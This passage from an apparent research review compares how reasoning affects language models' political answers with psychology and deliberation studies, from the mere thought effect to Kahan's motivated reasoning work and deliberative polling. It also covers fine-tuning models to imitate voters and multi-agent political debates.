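|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Smartvote | 56.0 | 63.4 | 55.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wahl-O-Mat | 28.2 | 49.0 | 37.3 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, American survey | 23.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, Smartvote | 60.5 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, Wahl-O-Mat | 26.2 | 42.9 | 31.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, American survey | 23.2 | 35.1 | 31.5 | 38.4 |
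| Magistral 24B, Smartvote | 66.2 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 70.7 |
| Magistral 24B, Wahl-O-Mat | 26.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Magistral 24B, American survey | 19.2 | 39.2 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

Adding the reward stage after supervised training raised the score in eight of the nine cases, by 1.3 to 6.5 points. These gains are modest, and the tests are small. The 18 Swiss candidates have 216 test questions in total, so three percentage points of accuracy would be six or seven answers. Training with the reward alone did worse than supervised training in eight cases, though it raised Magistral's score well above chance on both three-option tests.

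The experiment shows that rewarding answers can make a reasoning model more faithful to someone's politics, but the gains do not isolate the effect of reasoning. The supervised examples also contained reasoning, and no models received the same reward training while answering directly, so the same reward might help a model that writes no reasoning.

In one American example, Llama's argument changed along with its answer. Before training, Llama disagreed with the statement that unequal chances in life are not a big problem, on the grounds that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training on a right-wing respondent, it agreed, on the grounds that some inequality gives people an incentive to work and innovate. The new argument still mentioned opportunity but used it differently.

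Some of the written reasoning had little connection to the answer that followed. When asked about same-sex marriage, one model moved from equality for couples to areas free of street prostitution before choosing an answer. The training reward could not penalize this digression because it scored only the choice, the format and the length.

Accuracy was also higher for left-wing respondents than for right-wing ones, most clearly on Smartvote. Scores on the American data were lower overall, partly because of the neutral option, which the model predicted least accurately and right-wing respondents chose most often. Removing the neutral answers improved the scores of all three political groups, but the gap between left and right remained.

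Berdoz and colleagues tested whether the model's own left lean caused the Smartvote gap by reversing every candidate's answers and training new Llama models on them. Scores for left-wing candidates fell to about the right's original level, while scores for right-wing candidates rose but stayed below the left's original level. The model's lean probably explains some of the gap, since both groups' scores moved in the expected direction. It can't easily explain all of it, so the right-wing candidates' answers may also have been harder to predict from one another.

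The example arguments used in supervised training also affected the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced them with progressive arguments, predictions for right-wing candidates became much worse, while those for left-wing candidates did not consistently improve. Conservative arguments made predictions for left-wing candidates worse, though less severely. One-sided examples can therefore make a model worse at representing the other side, even when it is later rewarded for that side's answers.

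The trained Smartvote models also tended to land closer to the political center than the candidates they imitated. Those trained on right-wing candidates moved left, and those trained on left-wing and centrist candidates moved right. Prediction errors could produce this shift even if reasoning did not make the models more moderate. When a candidate is near one end of the spectrum, few of their answers could be more extreme, so most prediction errors move the model toward the middle.

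## What happens when people reflect alone

A person who thinks through a political question alone is the closest human counterpart to a model writing a chain of thought, because nobody else raises objections in either case. Psychologists have studied this kind of thinking since the 1970s, and their results don't show that it generally makes people more moderate or more extreme. Defending a view usually strengthens it. Explaining how a policy works makes people less confident that they understand it, but later experiments did not confirm an early finding that explaining also moderates their opinions. There is weak evidence that effortful thought moves people to the left.

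### Thinking without new information

Attitudes can become more extreme when people do nothing but think. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes how Abraham Tesser and his colleagues told students about fictitious strangers with likable or unlikable traits. Some students then sat quietly and thought about the strangers for a few minutes. Afterwards they liked the likable strangers more and the unlikable ones less, though they had learned nothing new. Psychologists call this the mere thought effect.

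One explanation is that thinking produces further ideas that fit the first impression. *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change* (Tesser and Cowan, 1975) tested this on 64 participants, who read four or eight pieces of information about fictitious people. Some then had time to think, while others did a distracting task. Thinking made attitudes clearly more extreme than distraction did when the descriptions were short, but not when they were long. This fits the explanation, since a few added ideas change an impression more when it rests on little information.

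In *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011) proposed that time to think can also make people more confident in their thoughts, which can make their attitudes more extreme even without new ideas.

Thinking about a subject does not always make attitudes toward it more extreme. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization* (Min, 2005) found in experiments on alcohol and food that mere thought made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analyzing reasons made them slightly less so. *The Effect of Message Credibility, Need for Cognitive Closure, and Information Sufficiency* reports that thinking can weaken an attitude when the information behind it came from a less credible source. An invented stranger is also a much simpler subject than a tax policy, on which most people have already heard arguments from both sides.

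### Reading evidence for both sides

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment on how people reason about mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, describe its design in detail and repeat it. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. They also read criticisms of each study and wrote short essays about it.

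The students rated how well each study was done, how convincing it was and how their own views had changed, all on scales from −8 to 8. In 2014, Guess and Coppock gave the same materials, with small adaptations, to 118 people online. The first two rows of the table show the rating of the study that found deterrence minus the rating of the study that found no deterrence.

| Measure | 1979, in favor | 1979, against | 2014, in favor | 2014, against |
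|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the studies were done | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| How convincing they were | +3.2 | −2.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 |
| Self-reported change in support for capital punishment | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Both groups rated the study that agreed with them more highly, a pattern called biased assimilation. Both also reported that their views had become stronger. Lord and colleagues concluded that the same mixed evidence had pushed the two sides further apart.

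Guess and Coppock accept the ratings but not the conclusion. Every student in the 1979 experiment read the same two studies, so there was no comparison group to isolate the effect of the evidence. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, then measured their support for capital punishment on a seven-point scale.

In the corrected estimates from *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, reading two studies in favor of deterrence, compared with two against it, raised support for capital punishment by 0.68 points among people who already favored it and by 0.23 points among opponents. The estimates for opponents were too uncertain to rule out no effect, but neither group moved away from the evidence. In a similar experiment with 1,169 participants, videos in favor of a higher minimum wage raised support by about 0.8 points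 among people who had opposed an increase.

People can rate unwelcome evidence harshly and still move toward it. Asking people how much their views have changed also produces different results from measuring those views before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found in four studies that biased ratings were associated with self-reported attitude change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found that mixed evidence drives the two sides apart.

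Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently. They distinguished this from moving from a neutral to a moderate position, which they suggested calling "articulating a position". Either change in a language model would raise the strength score that researchers give it, but Kuhn and Lao count only a shift from a moderate view to an extreme one as polarization.

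### Whether better reasoners are more partisan

Motivated reasoning means judging information by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) proposed that more reflective people should show more of it, whereas they should show less if it results from careless thinking. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends and allies can harm that person. Good reasoners may therefore use their skill to defend their group's position.

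Kahan tested this on 1,750 American adults. They took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three word problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Only 13% of the sample got this problem right.

Kahan then told one group that people who accept climate change had scored higher on the test, and another that people who reject it had scored higher. A control group heard neither. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they agreed that the test measured how reflective and open-minded someone is. The table shows the average ratings.

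| What participants heard | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| No information about climate views | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who accept climate change scored higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who reject climate change scored higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

People on both sides were more likely to call the test valid when its results favored their side, and this bias was about equally strong on each side. The bias was also larger among more reflective people, but the difference was clear in only one condition. When participants were told that people who reject climate change had scored higher, the partisan gap in the chance of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points wider (±19) among people with two correct answers than among those with none. When they were told the opposite, the gap was only 8 points wider (±11).

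Kahan compared people who differ in how they usually think, rather than having the same people think more or less. In his sample, test scores also rose with education and income. The equivalent for models would be comparing a reasoning-trained model with an ordinary one, rather than turning thinking mode on and off in the same model. Those two models differ in more than reasoning.

In a related and more famous experiment by Kahan and colleagues, participants had to work out from a table of numbers whether gun control had reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better when the right answer suited their politics, but this advantage disappeared when it didn't. Attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general, but no sign that it was worse among numerate people. A guest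 post published by Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, reported reproducing the effect with 746 participants, but did not find greater polarization among the highly numerate.

Kahan and a coauthor argued that the failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) addressed this with a sample of 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, twice the size of the original. One of the original researchers had agreed that the panel was suitable. The experiment covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

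Participants showed bias: they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numerical skill helped almost equally whether or not the answer suited them (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the bias was 19 points among people with below-average numerical skill and 2 points among the rest. That difference could be due to chance, but Kahan predicted the opposite, that bias would be larger among people with more numerical skill.

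### Two accounts of what reasoning is for

These results bear on a dispute about why people reason. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning developed mainly for exchanging arguments with others. In their account, people who want to persuade look for points that favor their own side and don't examine them closely, because the other person will. When people reason alone, nobody raises objections, so they collect support for views they already hold. Mercier and Sperber therefore predict better results when people who disagree reason together. An article in Reason magazine, *Study Shows Smart Liberals, Conservatives, and Libertarians Are Easiest to Fool*, presented Kahan's experiment as evidence that people also use reasoning to convince themselves.

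David Rand, who also worked on the 2023 replication, and Gordon Pennycook argue that people more often go wrong because they don't think enough. In their studies of false news, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the false ones suited their politics.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Pennycook and Rand studied questions with correct answers, where careful thought can expose a mistake. A person considering whether taxes should rise can make no factual errors and still gather arguments for only one side. Stagnaro and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that skilled reasoners are especially biased about facts, but they don't show that reflection makes people less attached to their values.

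### Explaining how a policy works

The kind of thinking may matter more than the amount. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach et al., 2013) suggested that many people hold strong opinions on policies because they overestimate how well they understand them. If so, having to explain a policy step by step should reveal gaps in their understanding and make their opinions more moderate.

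In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each then explained in writing how two of the policies work. Their ratings fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

As with the strength score for models, the researchers measured extremity as the distance between a person's position and the midpoint of another seven-point scale, so it ran from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who stated their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to give a milder answer after explaining badly, so the researchers also looked at 111 others who stated their positions only afterwards. Their average was 1.19, also below the first group's initial 1.41. Both differences were statistically significant, but each was less than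 a quarter of a step on the scale.

A second experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's position. Opinions again became milder after explaining, but not after listing reasons. Reasons can rest on values or feelings, so a person can list several without finding out how little they know about the policy. In a third experiment, people who had explained a policy gave less money to political groups that campaigned on it.

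Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio later ran three replications, publishing their plans before collecting data. Two repeated the second experiment, with 306 and 405 participants, and one repeated the third, with 343. People again reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their positions did not become significantly milder. Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that justifying a belief strengthens it.

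*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) also failed to reproduce the moderation. According to FORRT's replication database entry, *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, its results suggest that people take more extreme positions when they articulate their understanding of a policy. The replications had far more participants than the second experiment, and together they make it unlikely that a short written explanation reliably moderates opinions. They also show that people can notice their own ignorance without changing their position.

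### Expecting to justify an opinion

In Philip Tetlock's 1983 experiment, *Accountability and complexity of thought*, participants wrote down their thoughts on controversial issues before stating their positions. Some expected to remain anonymous, and others expected to justify their views to someone who was liberal, conservative or whose politics they didn't know. Those who knew the other person's politics moved their stated positions toward that person's. Those who expected to justify their views but didn't know the other person's politics thought in more complex ways, weighing more considerations and the trade-offs between them.

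Tetlock's participants adjusted to a known audience, much as the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested gave more conservative answers to a conservative Republican. Tetlock's experiment also suggests that reasoning for an unknown reader, as models usually do when they answer questionnaires, could make thinking more balanced.

Later work shows that the effect depends on what people have to justify. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook on an American energy law. People who expected to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party's position. People who expected to justify their opinion of the law answered much like the control group.

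### Effort and political direction

Scott Eidelman and colleagues argued in *Low-Effort Thought Promotes Political Conservatism* (2012) that people give more conservative answers when they think less. Among customers leaving a bar, those with more alcohol in their blood expressed more conservative views. In three experiments, people gave more conservative answers when they were distracted by another task, had to answer quickly or were told to think only superficially.

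The bar study is the weakest of the four because the researchers didn't decide who drank. The other three assigned people to conditions at random, but two of them measured reactions to short political terms. A quick reaction to a word such as "authority" may not match a person's opinion of a detailed policy.

In *Analytic Thought Training Promotes Liberalism on Contextualized (But Not Stable) Political Opinions* (2017), Onurcan Yilmaz and Adil Saribay trained people to think analytically. The training made their answers to particular questions set in a context more liberal, but did not change their more settled political views. Such an effect could change a survey result without changing anyone's general outlook.

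In a sample chosen to resemble the American population, Kahan found a correlation of −0.02 between conservatism and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is indistinguishable from zero. Republicans scored slightly higher than Democrats, averaging 0.66 and 0.52 correct answers out of three. If thinking harder generally moved people left, one might expect higher scorers to be more left-wing. Two earlier studies that Kahan reviewed did find slightly lower scores among conservatives, but one had recruited visitors to a website about political psychology, and the other used online workers, who leaned liberal.

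This removes one reason to expect a general link between reflection and left-wing views. It doesn't refute Eidelman and colleagues, because a person could move left when thinking harder even if reflective people are no more left-wing on average.

The Qwen models shift slightly left in thinking mode, which fits the idea that more effort produces more left-leaning answers, but the human explanation is hard to apply to them. According to Eidelman and colleagues, conservative answers come most easily to people. Most language models already lean left when they answer questionnaires directly, so their easiest answer is usually not the conservative one.

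### The human experiments repeated with language models

Pate and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four political experiments with 8,558 human participants. One experiment covered the energy law, another fracking and carbon nanotubes, a third oil drilling and immigration, and the fourth taxes and education. Each was designed to make some participants seek an accurate answer and others follow their party or an existing attitude, for example by telling the second group that the two parties were deeply divided on the issue.

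For each experiment, the researchers checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support had the same effect on a model's. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that equals 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if they have opposite orders and about 0 if they are unrelated. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and most were below 0.33. On fracking and nanotubes, the models supported the technology in nearly every condition, including those that had reduced people's support.

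The models therefore didn't reproduce the human results, but this is weak evidence that they reason impartially. A party's endorsement influences people who belong to that party, and most of the tests gave the models no party or other identity. When the researchers repeated the fracking and nanotube experiment with personal details such as age, income and party, the correlations stayed below 0.24. Pate and colleagues note that other researchers have found motivated reasoning in models with an assigned identity, so the result may depend on the task.

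The main tests included an ordinary model and a reasoning model from each of five companies. Four of the five reasoning models gave too few answers to analyze in at least two of the experiments. Across all the experiments, this happened 11 times with reasoning models and 7 times with ordinary ones. The gap may have more to do with token limits than with reluctance to answer. The reasoning models had a limit of 2,000 tokens, which also had to cover their hidden reasoning, so some may have run out before answering. Early tests with 1,000 tokens had produced many missing answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the worst case, with too many missing answers in all four experiments. The paper doesn't report turning on its extended thinking, which is off by default.

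In the clearest test of reasoning, Pate and colleagues repeated all four experiments on the five ordinary models with a prompt to give reasoning before the final answer. The prompt didn't make the models more like people. In the 11 cases where a model gave enough answers both with and without the prompt, its correlation with the human results fell in seven, rose in three and stayed the same in one.

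Reasoning did make the models' answers more consistent with each other. In two of the experiments, models rated both their support for a policy and the arguments for and against it. The table shows how closely support followed the difference between the ratings of the arguments for and against in each condition, again using Kendall's tau. A dash means too many answers were missing.

| Respondent | Drilling and immigration: direct → reasoning | Taxes and education: direct → reasoning |
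|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.39 → – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.31 → 0.66 |
| Mistral 8x7B | – → 0.72 | – → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.68 |
| People in the original studies | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The correlation rose in six of the seven cases that allow a comparison. It would rise whether reasoning led the models to weigh the arguments before taking a position or to settle on a position first and then rate the arguments to match. The second possibility is closer to what Mercier and Sperber describe.

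The prompt also produced more complete sets of answers. Scoring may explain part of this, because a researcher read the longer replies by hand when the program found no number in them. Without the prompt, six models often failed to answer the drilling and immigration questions when they had no arguments to read, much as Claude Opus 4 did on gun control in Triedman and Shmatikov's tests. Reasoning may help by giving a model its own arguments to draw on.

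### What carries over from people to models

The finding about people that best matches the evidence on models is that reasoning can produce arguments for an existing view. Cox and colleagues could often predict a small model's answer before it began to reason, especially on social judgments. Reasoning did not always make models' stated opinions stronger, as it did people's in Tesser's experiments. Opinion strength fell in four of the ten models that Kour and colleagues tested. Some of the increases in the other six may be closer to what Kuhn and Lao call articulating a position, because the models that gained most had started with many neutral answers or refusals.

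Fernbach and colleagues asked 87 people for their positions before and after they gave an explanation, which showed how each person changed. Those people remembered their first answer and may have wanted to be consistent with it. When a model answers once with thinking off and once with thinking on, neither run has access to the other, so a difference between the answers isn't a change of mind. The closest human equivalent is the comparison between separate groups, one stating its positions before explaining and the other only afterwards. Kour and colleagues' self-reflection prompt is closer to the before-and-after design, because the model sees its earlier answer.

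Separate runs also let researchers give the same model the same question hundreds of times in each mode, which provides the comparison group that the 1979 experiment lacked. But 100 runs show how much one model's answers vary, while a sample of 100 people includes different starting views, so researchers can see whether the two sides move apart.

To look for the mere thought effect in a single model, researchers would have to use its starting position on each question. If d is the average direct answer and r the average answer after reasoning, both on a scale from −1 to 1, then:

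polarization = mean over questions of sign(d) × (r − d)

Suppose reasoning moves one answer from +0.5 to +0.7 and another from −0.5 to −0.7. The average direction stays at zero, but this score is +0.2 because both answers moved further toward the side they started on. A negative score would mean moderation. The sign of d should come from a separate set of direct runs. Otherwise, answers that landed on one side by chance would tend to fall back toward neutral in the reasoning runs, and reasoning would falsely appear to moderate them.

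The prompt should also specify what kind of reflection the model does. A model told to think step by step might defend a position, list considerations for both sides or explain how a policy works, and these have different effects in people. Researchers could hold the sampling settings and reasoning length fixed and ask the same model to explain how a flat tax works before answering, to give reasons for its position, or to prepare to justify its answer to a reader whose politics aren't stated.

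## What happens when people deliberate in groups

In a discussion, people hear others' arguments and learn where others stand, which doesn't happen when they reflect alone. Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme after talking. Mixed groups with balanced information and a moderator usually don't, and the partisans in them often move closer together. A model reasoning alone doesn't closely resemble either kind of group. Researchers have had several models discuss politics, but the results differ on which way the models' positions move.

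### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes group polarization, a pattern that researchers have found in many countries and on many subjects. After a discussion, members of a group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward. People who mildly support gun control, for example, tend to support it strongly after talking to each other. The term refers to a whole group moving further to one side, not to two camps moving apart.

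The research began with decisions about risk. In the early 1960s, J. A. F. Stoner gave management students 12 problems, such as whether someone with a secure job should join a new company with an uncertain future. The students answered alone, agreed on an answer as a group, and then answered alone again. Twelve of the 13 groups took more risk than their members had typically favored beforehand. In the final individual answers, 39% of opinions had moved toward risk, 16% had moved toward caution, and 45% had stayed the same.

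In later experiments, some problems made groups more cautious, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on which way members leaned at the start, and the shift was larger when they started further from the middle.

Conformity can't explain this shift, because if everyone moved toward the group's average, opinions would become more alike but the average would stay the same. Sunstein gives two other explanations, both with strong experimental support.

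The first is a lopsided pool of arguments. Suppose three people each know two arguments for stricter gun laws and one against. If their arguments in favor are all different but their argument against is the same, each will know six arguments in favor and one against after they talk. All three can become more confident even if none of them is biased or wants to fit in.

The second explanation is that people compare themselves with others. People who think of themselves as fairly bold may discover that the rest of the group is just as bold, and take a riskier position to still seem bold by comparison. In one experiment, people who learned the others' positions without hearing any arguments still shifted toward risk, about half as far as people who had a discussion. Sunstein points out that this doesn't prove people were protecting their image, because another person's opinion can also be evidence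 about the right answer.

Not every group polarizes. People shift less when they are seated further apart, and more when they feel they belong together or face a rival group. Groups tend to move toward the middle when their members are drawn equally from two extremes, or when they hear convincing new arguments against their initial view. On questions of fact, a group often moves toward the view of a minority that has accurate information.

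### Like-minded groups in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) studied group discussions among 63 people from two Colorado cities. Groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and groups from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

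*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that the discussions also significantly reduced differences of opinion within the groups. Even the opinions stated anonymously became more extreme and more uniform, so people weren't just going along with the group in public. This doesn't rule out social comparison, because people may also want to live up to their own image of themselves.

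The experiment had only 63 participants, and people who talk to each other don't change their minds independently, so they provide less evidence than 63 people studied separately would. All the groups were also like-minded, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if people from Boulder had talked to people from Colorado Springs.

### Random samples and balanced briefings

Deliberative polling is a method for holding such mixed discussions. The organizers survey a random sample of the public, then bring the participants together, usually for a weekend. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with each other. They then retake the survey in private. The groups don't vote or try to reach agreement.

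*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on the best-known example, "America in One Room". In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They talked in groups of about 13 and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before and after. A control group of 844 people who did not attend answered the same questions.

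The researchers focused on the 26 proposals on which the parties were furthest apart. On each, most Democrats who took a side were on one side and most Republicans on the other, and at least 15% of each party gave the most extreme rating possible. The table shows average ratings for six of the 26. The gaps are calculated from unrounded averages.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
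| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying for legal status | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 7.3 → 8.2 | 4.5 → 6.4 | 2.8 → 1.8 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 → 9.1 | 3.7 → 4.5 | 5.2 → 4.5 |
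| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

The parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals, though not on the Green New Deal. The control group hardly changed. People with the most extreme views moved too. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it 6.5 on average afterwards, while Democrats who had given it a 0 gave it 0.7. Some of this would happen in any second survey, because people at the end of a scale can only move inward. But almost all the changes on immigration were still significant when compared with the control group.

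On the first four proposals in the table, both parties moved toward a more open immigration policy. Republicans moved further, so the gap between the parties shrank even though Democrats became more extreme.

The whole sample can polarize in Sunstein's sense, with its average moving further from the midpoint on the side where it began, even while the parties converge. For example, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, average support for protecting people brought to the country as children would have risen from 6.7 to 7.7. Whether the small groups polarized therefore needs a separate test.

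*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, uses data from 21 deliberative polls to test whether opinions within small groups become more alike and whether a group's average moves toward the nearer end of the scale, which is known as group polarization. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, there was no strong or regular tendency toward either. Opinions became slightly more alike, and the averages moved slightly toward the middle. If group polarization were a general law of discussion, it should have appeared clearly in a sample this large.

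Fishkin and colleagues argue that deliberative polls remove both of the causes Sunstein gives for polarization. The briefings and moderators keep the pool of arguments from becoming lopsided, and private questionnaires limit the pressure to keep up with the group. They expect partisans to converge because many have only ever heard their own side's case. Sunstein had similarly noted in 1999 that Fishkin's groups didn't systematically polarize, and he attributed this to the materials they received. The two sides therefore agree about much of the evidence and differ mainly over how often real discussions resemble a deliberative poll.

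### Objections, and how long the effects last

If the briefing determines which arguments people hear, whoever writes it can influence the result. Sunstein acknowledges that nobody can decide what counts as a suitable range of views without first making some judgment about the issue. In Dallas, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the materials. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but that is weak evidence about the briefing.

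*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a single left-right score. Participants moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy. The move right on the economy is hard to reconcile with a general left slant in the briefings, but the briefing on any one subject could still have favored a side.

It is also unclear whether moderation is the right goal, since a good argument can justify a move away from the center. Lindell notes that people usually see moderation as the desirable outcome of deliberation because it suggests that participants with extreme views have found merit in other positions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that opinion change after deliberation was related to which well-reasoned arguments people took up, and that standard measures of polarization can miss the resulting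 patterns.

Most of the changes in policy opinions did not last. Ten months after the Dallas weekend, participants had moved much of the way back toward their original positions, and the remaining difference from the control group had largely disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine the poll's purpose, which is to find out what the public thinks just after considering an issue carefully.

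In their voting a year after the event, however, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The researchers attribute the difference to greater political engagement. But participants had to agree to spend a weekend in Dallas and the control group didn't, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the surveys missed.

### Whether information or discussion does the work

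A deliberative poll combines reading, questions to experts and conversation, so its overall result doesn't show which part changes people's minds. The difference matters for language models because a chain of thought might be able to replace private reflection but not a conversation.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer tried to separate these parts in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003). They followed a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, as it considered the future of a controversial road through the Daintree rainforest. They measured the jurors' opinions at the start, after an information phase, and after group discussion. Opinions changed more during the information phase than during the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads, before formal discussion begins.

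This was one small jury, and the order of the phases was fixed, so jurors may have had less left to change by the time the discussion began. The information phase also wasn't purely private, since the jurors saw the site and heard witnesses together and knew they would soon have to discuss the road.

Some deliberative polls suggest otherwise. Fishkin and colleagues cite two studies in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. The difference may be that a juror who questions witnesses and expects to debate the issue has more reason to think hard than someone who only receives a briefing. If so, private reflection can change opinions a good deal, provided people have new material to consider and a reason to consider it.

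### Which of these conditions a model's reasoning meets

The group experiments suggest which conditions lead to polarization or moderation. The table compares those conditions with the ones a model works under when it writes a chain of thought by itself.

| Condition | Usual effect in a group | A model reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Members lean the same way | more extreme | one author, which usually has a lean of its own |
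| Most arguments favor one side | more extreme | training sets the pool of arguments, and the model chooses among them |
| Members learn each other's positions | more extreme | no other members, though the prompt may hint at what the user thinks |
| Balanced briefing and a moderator | similar or more moderate | only if the prompt supplies them |
| Opponents who argue back | more moderate, if the sides are evenly matched | none, unless the model writes objections itself |

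The comparison with group deliberation is least certain for the pool of arguments. A model has been trained on far more political argument, from every side, than any group of 13 people has read, so in principle it could supply the arguments itself. But the three people in the gun-law example learned new arguments from each other, while a model reasoning alone can only add points from its training that a quick answer would have left out. Whether this makes its answer more moderate depends on which points it tends to write down.

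Elbouanani and colleagues found that changing the political material used in further training could substantially alter models' preference for left-leaning users' arguments. Two models that reason for the same length of time could therefore move in different directions because their training material differed.

A model can write objections to its own view, but it also writes the replies and determines when an objection has been answered. A human opponent can reject a weak reply. The model's replies may still be fair to the objections, but nothing outside the model ensures this.

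Having no personal stake could make a model's reasoning less partisan or less careful. A model has no friends in a political party to disappoint, so it lacks one reason people have for defending their side. It also lacks the motives that Fishkin and colleagues rely on to make participants careful, such as having to justify an opinion to the rest of the group. Any substitute for these motives has to come from training or the prompt.

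A prompt can at least supply a balanced briefing, as Barmettler's longer ballot texts did. But his models had to vote without explaining their choices, so his study doesn't show how reasoning about the briefing would affect their votes.

### When several models discuss politics

Researchers can give a model real discussion partners by connecting several copies of it or several different models. Each model or copy, usually called an agent, receives a role and reads what the others write.

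In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), three agents debated as a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated politics. Their topics were abortion, gun laws, illegal immigration and a factory that would create jobs but harm the environment. The researchers ran ten debates per topic, each with ten rounds plus opening and closing statements. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each statement agreed with a position.

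The Republican agents generally moved toward the Democrats, while the Democrats and the neutral agents stayed near their starting points. The neutral agents were closer to the Democrats throughout. Bandaru and colleagues set out to extend an earlier study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, which also found that agents' attitudes converged toward the left. In that study, though, the agents rated themselves.

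The Republican agents may have gradually slipped out of their role over ten rounds and returned to the model's default answers, which usually lean left, rather than being persuaded. Some of the results fit this explanation. When two Republican agents debated alone, one typically abandoned its role and argued the other side. The agents based on DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning-trained model in the study, followed their assigned politics poorly, and their scores stayed close together in every debate. The study ran R1 on ordinary graphics cards, so this was almost certainly a small model trained on R1's outputs rather than the full version.

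The move left wasn't universal either. In the debate on gun laws, a Republican agent based on Llama 3.2 at first agreed more with stricter laws, then opposed them more strongly than before. On three of the four topics, the order of speakers also affected the early rounds. All the agents took positions further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did, but the order made little difference by the end.

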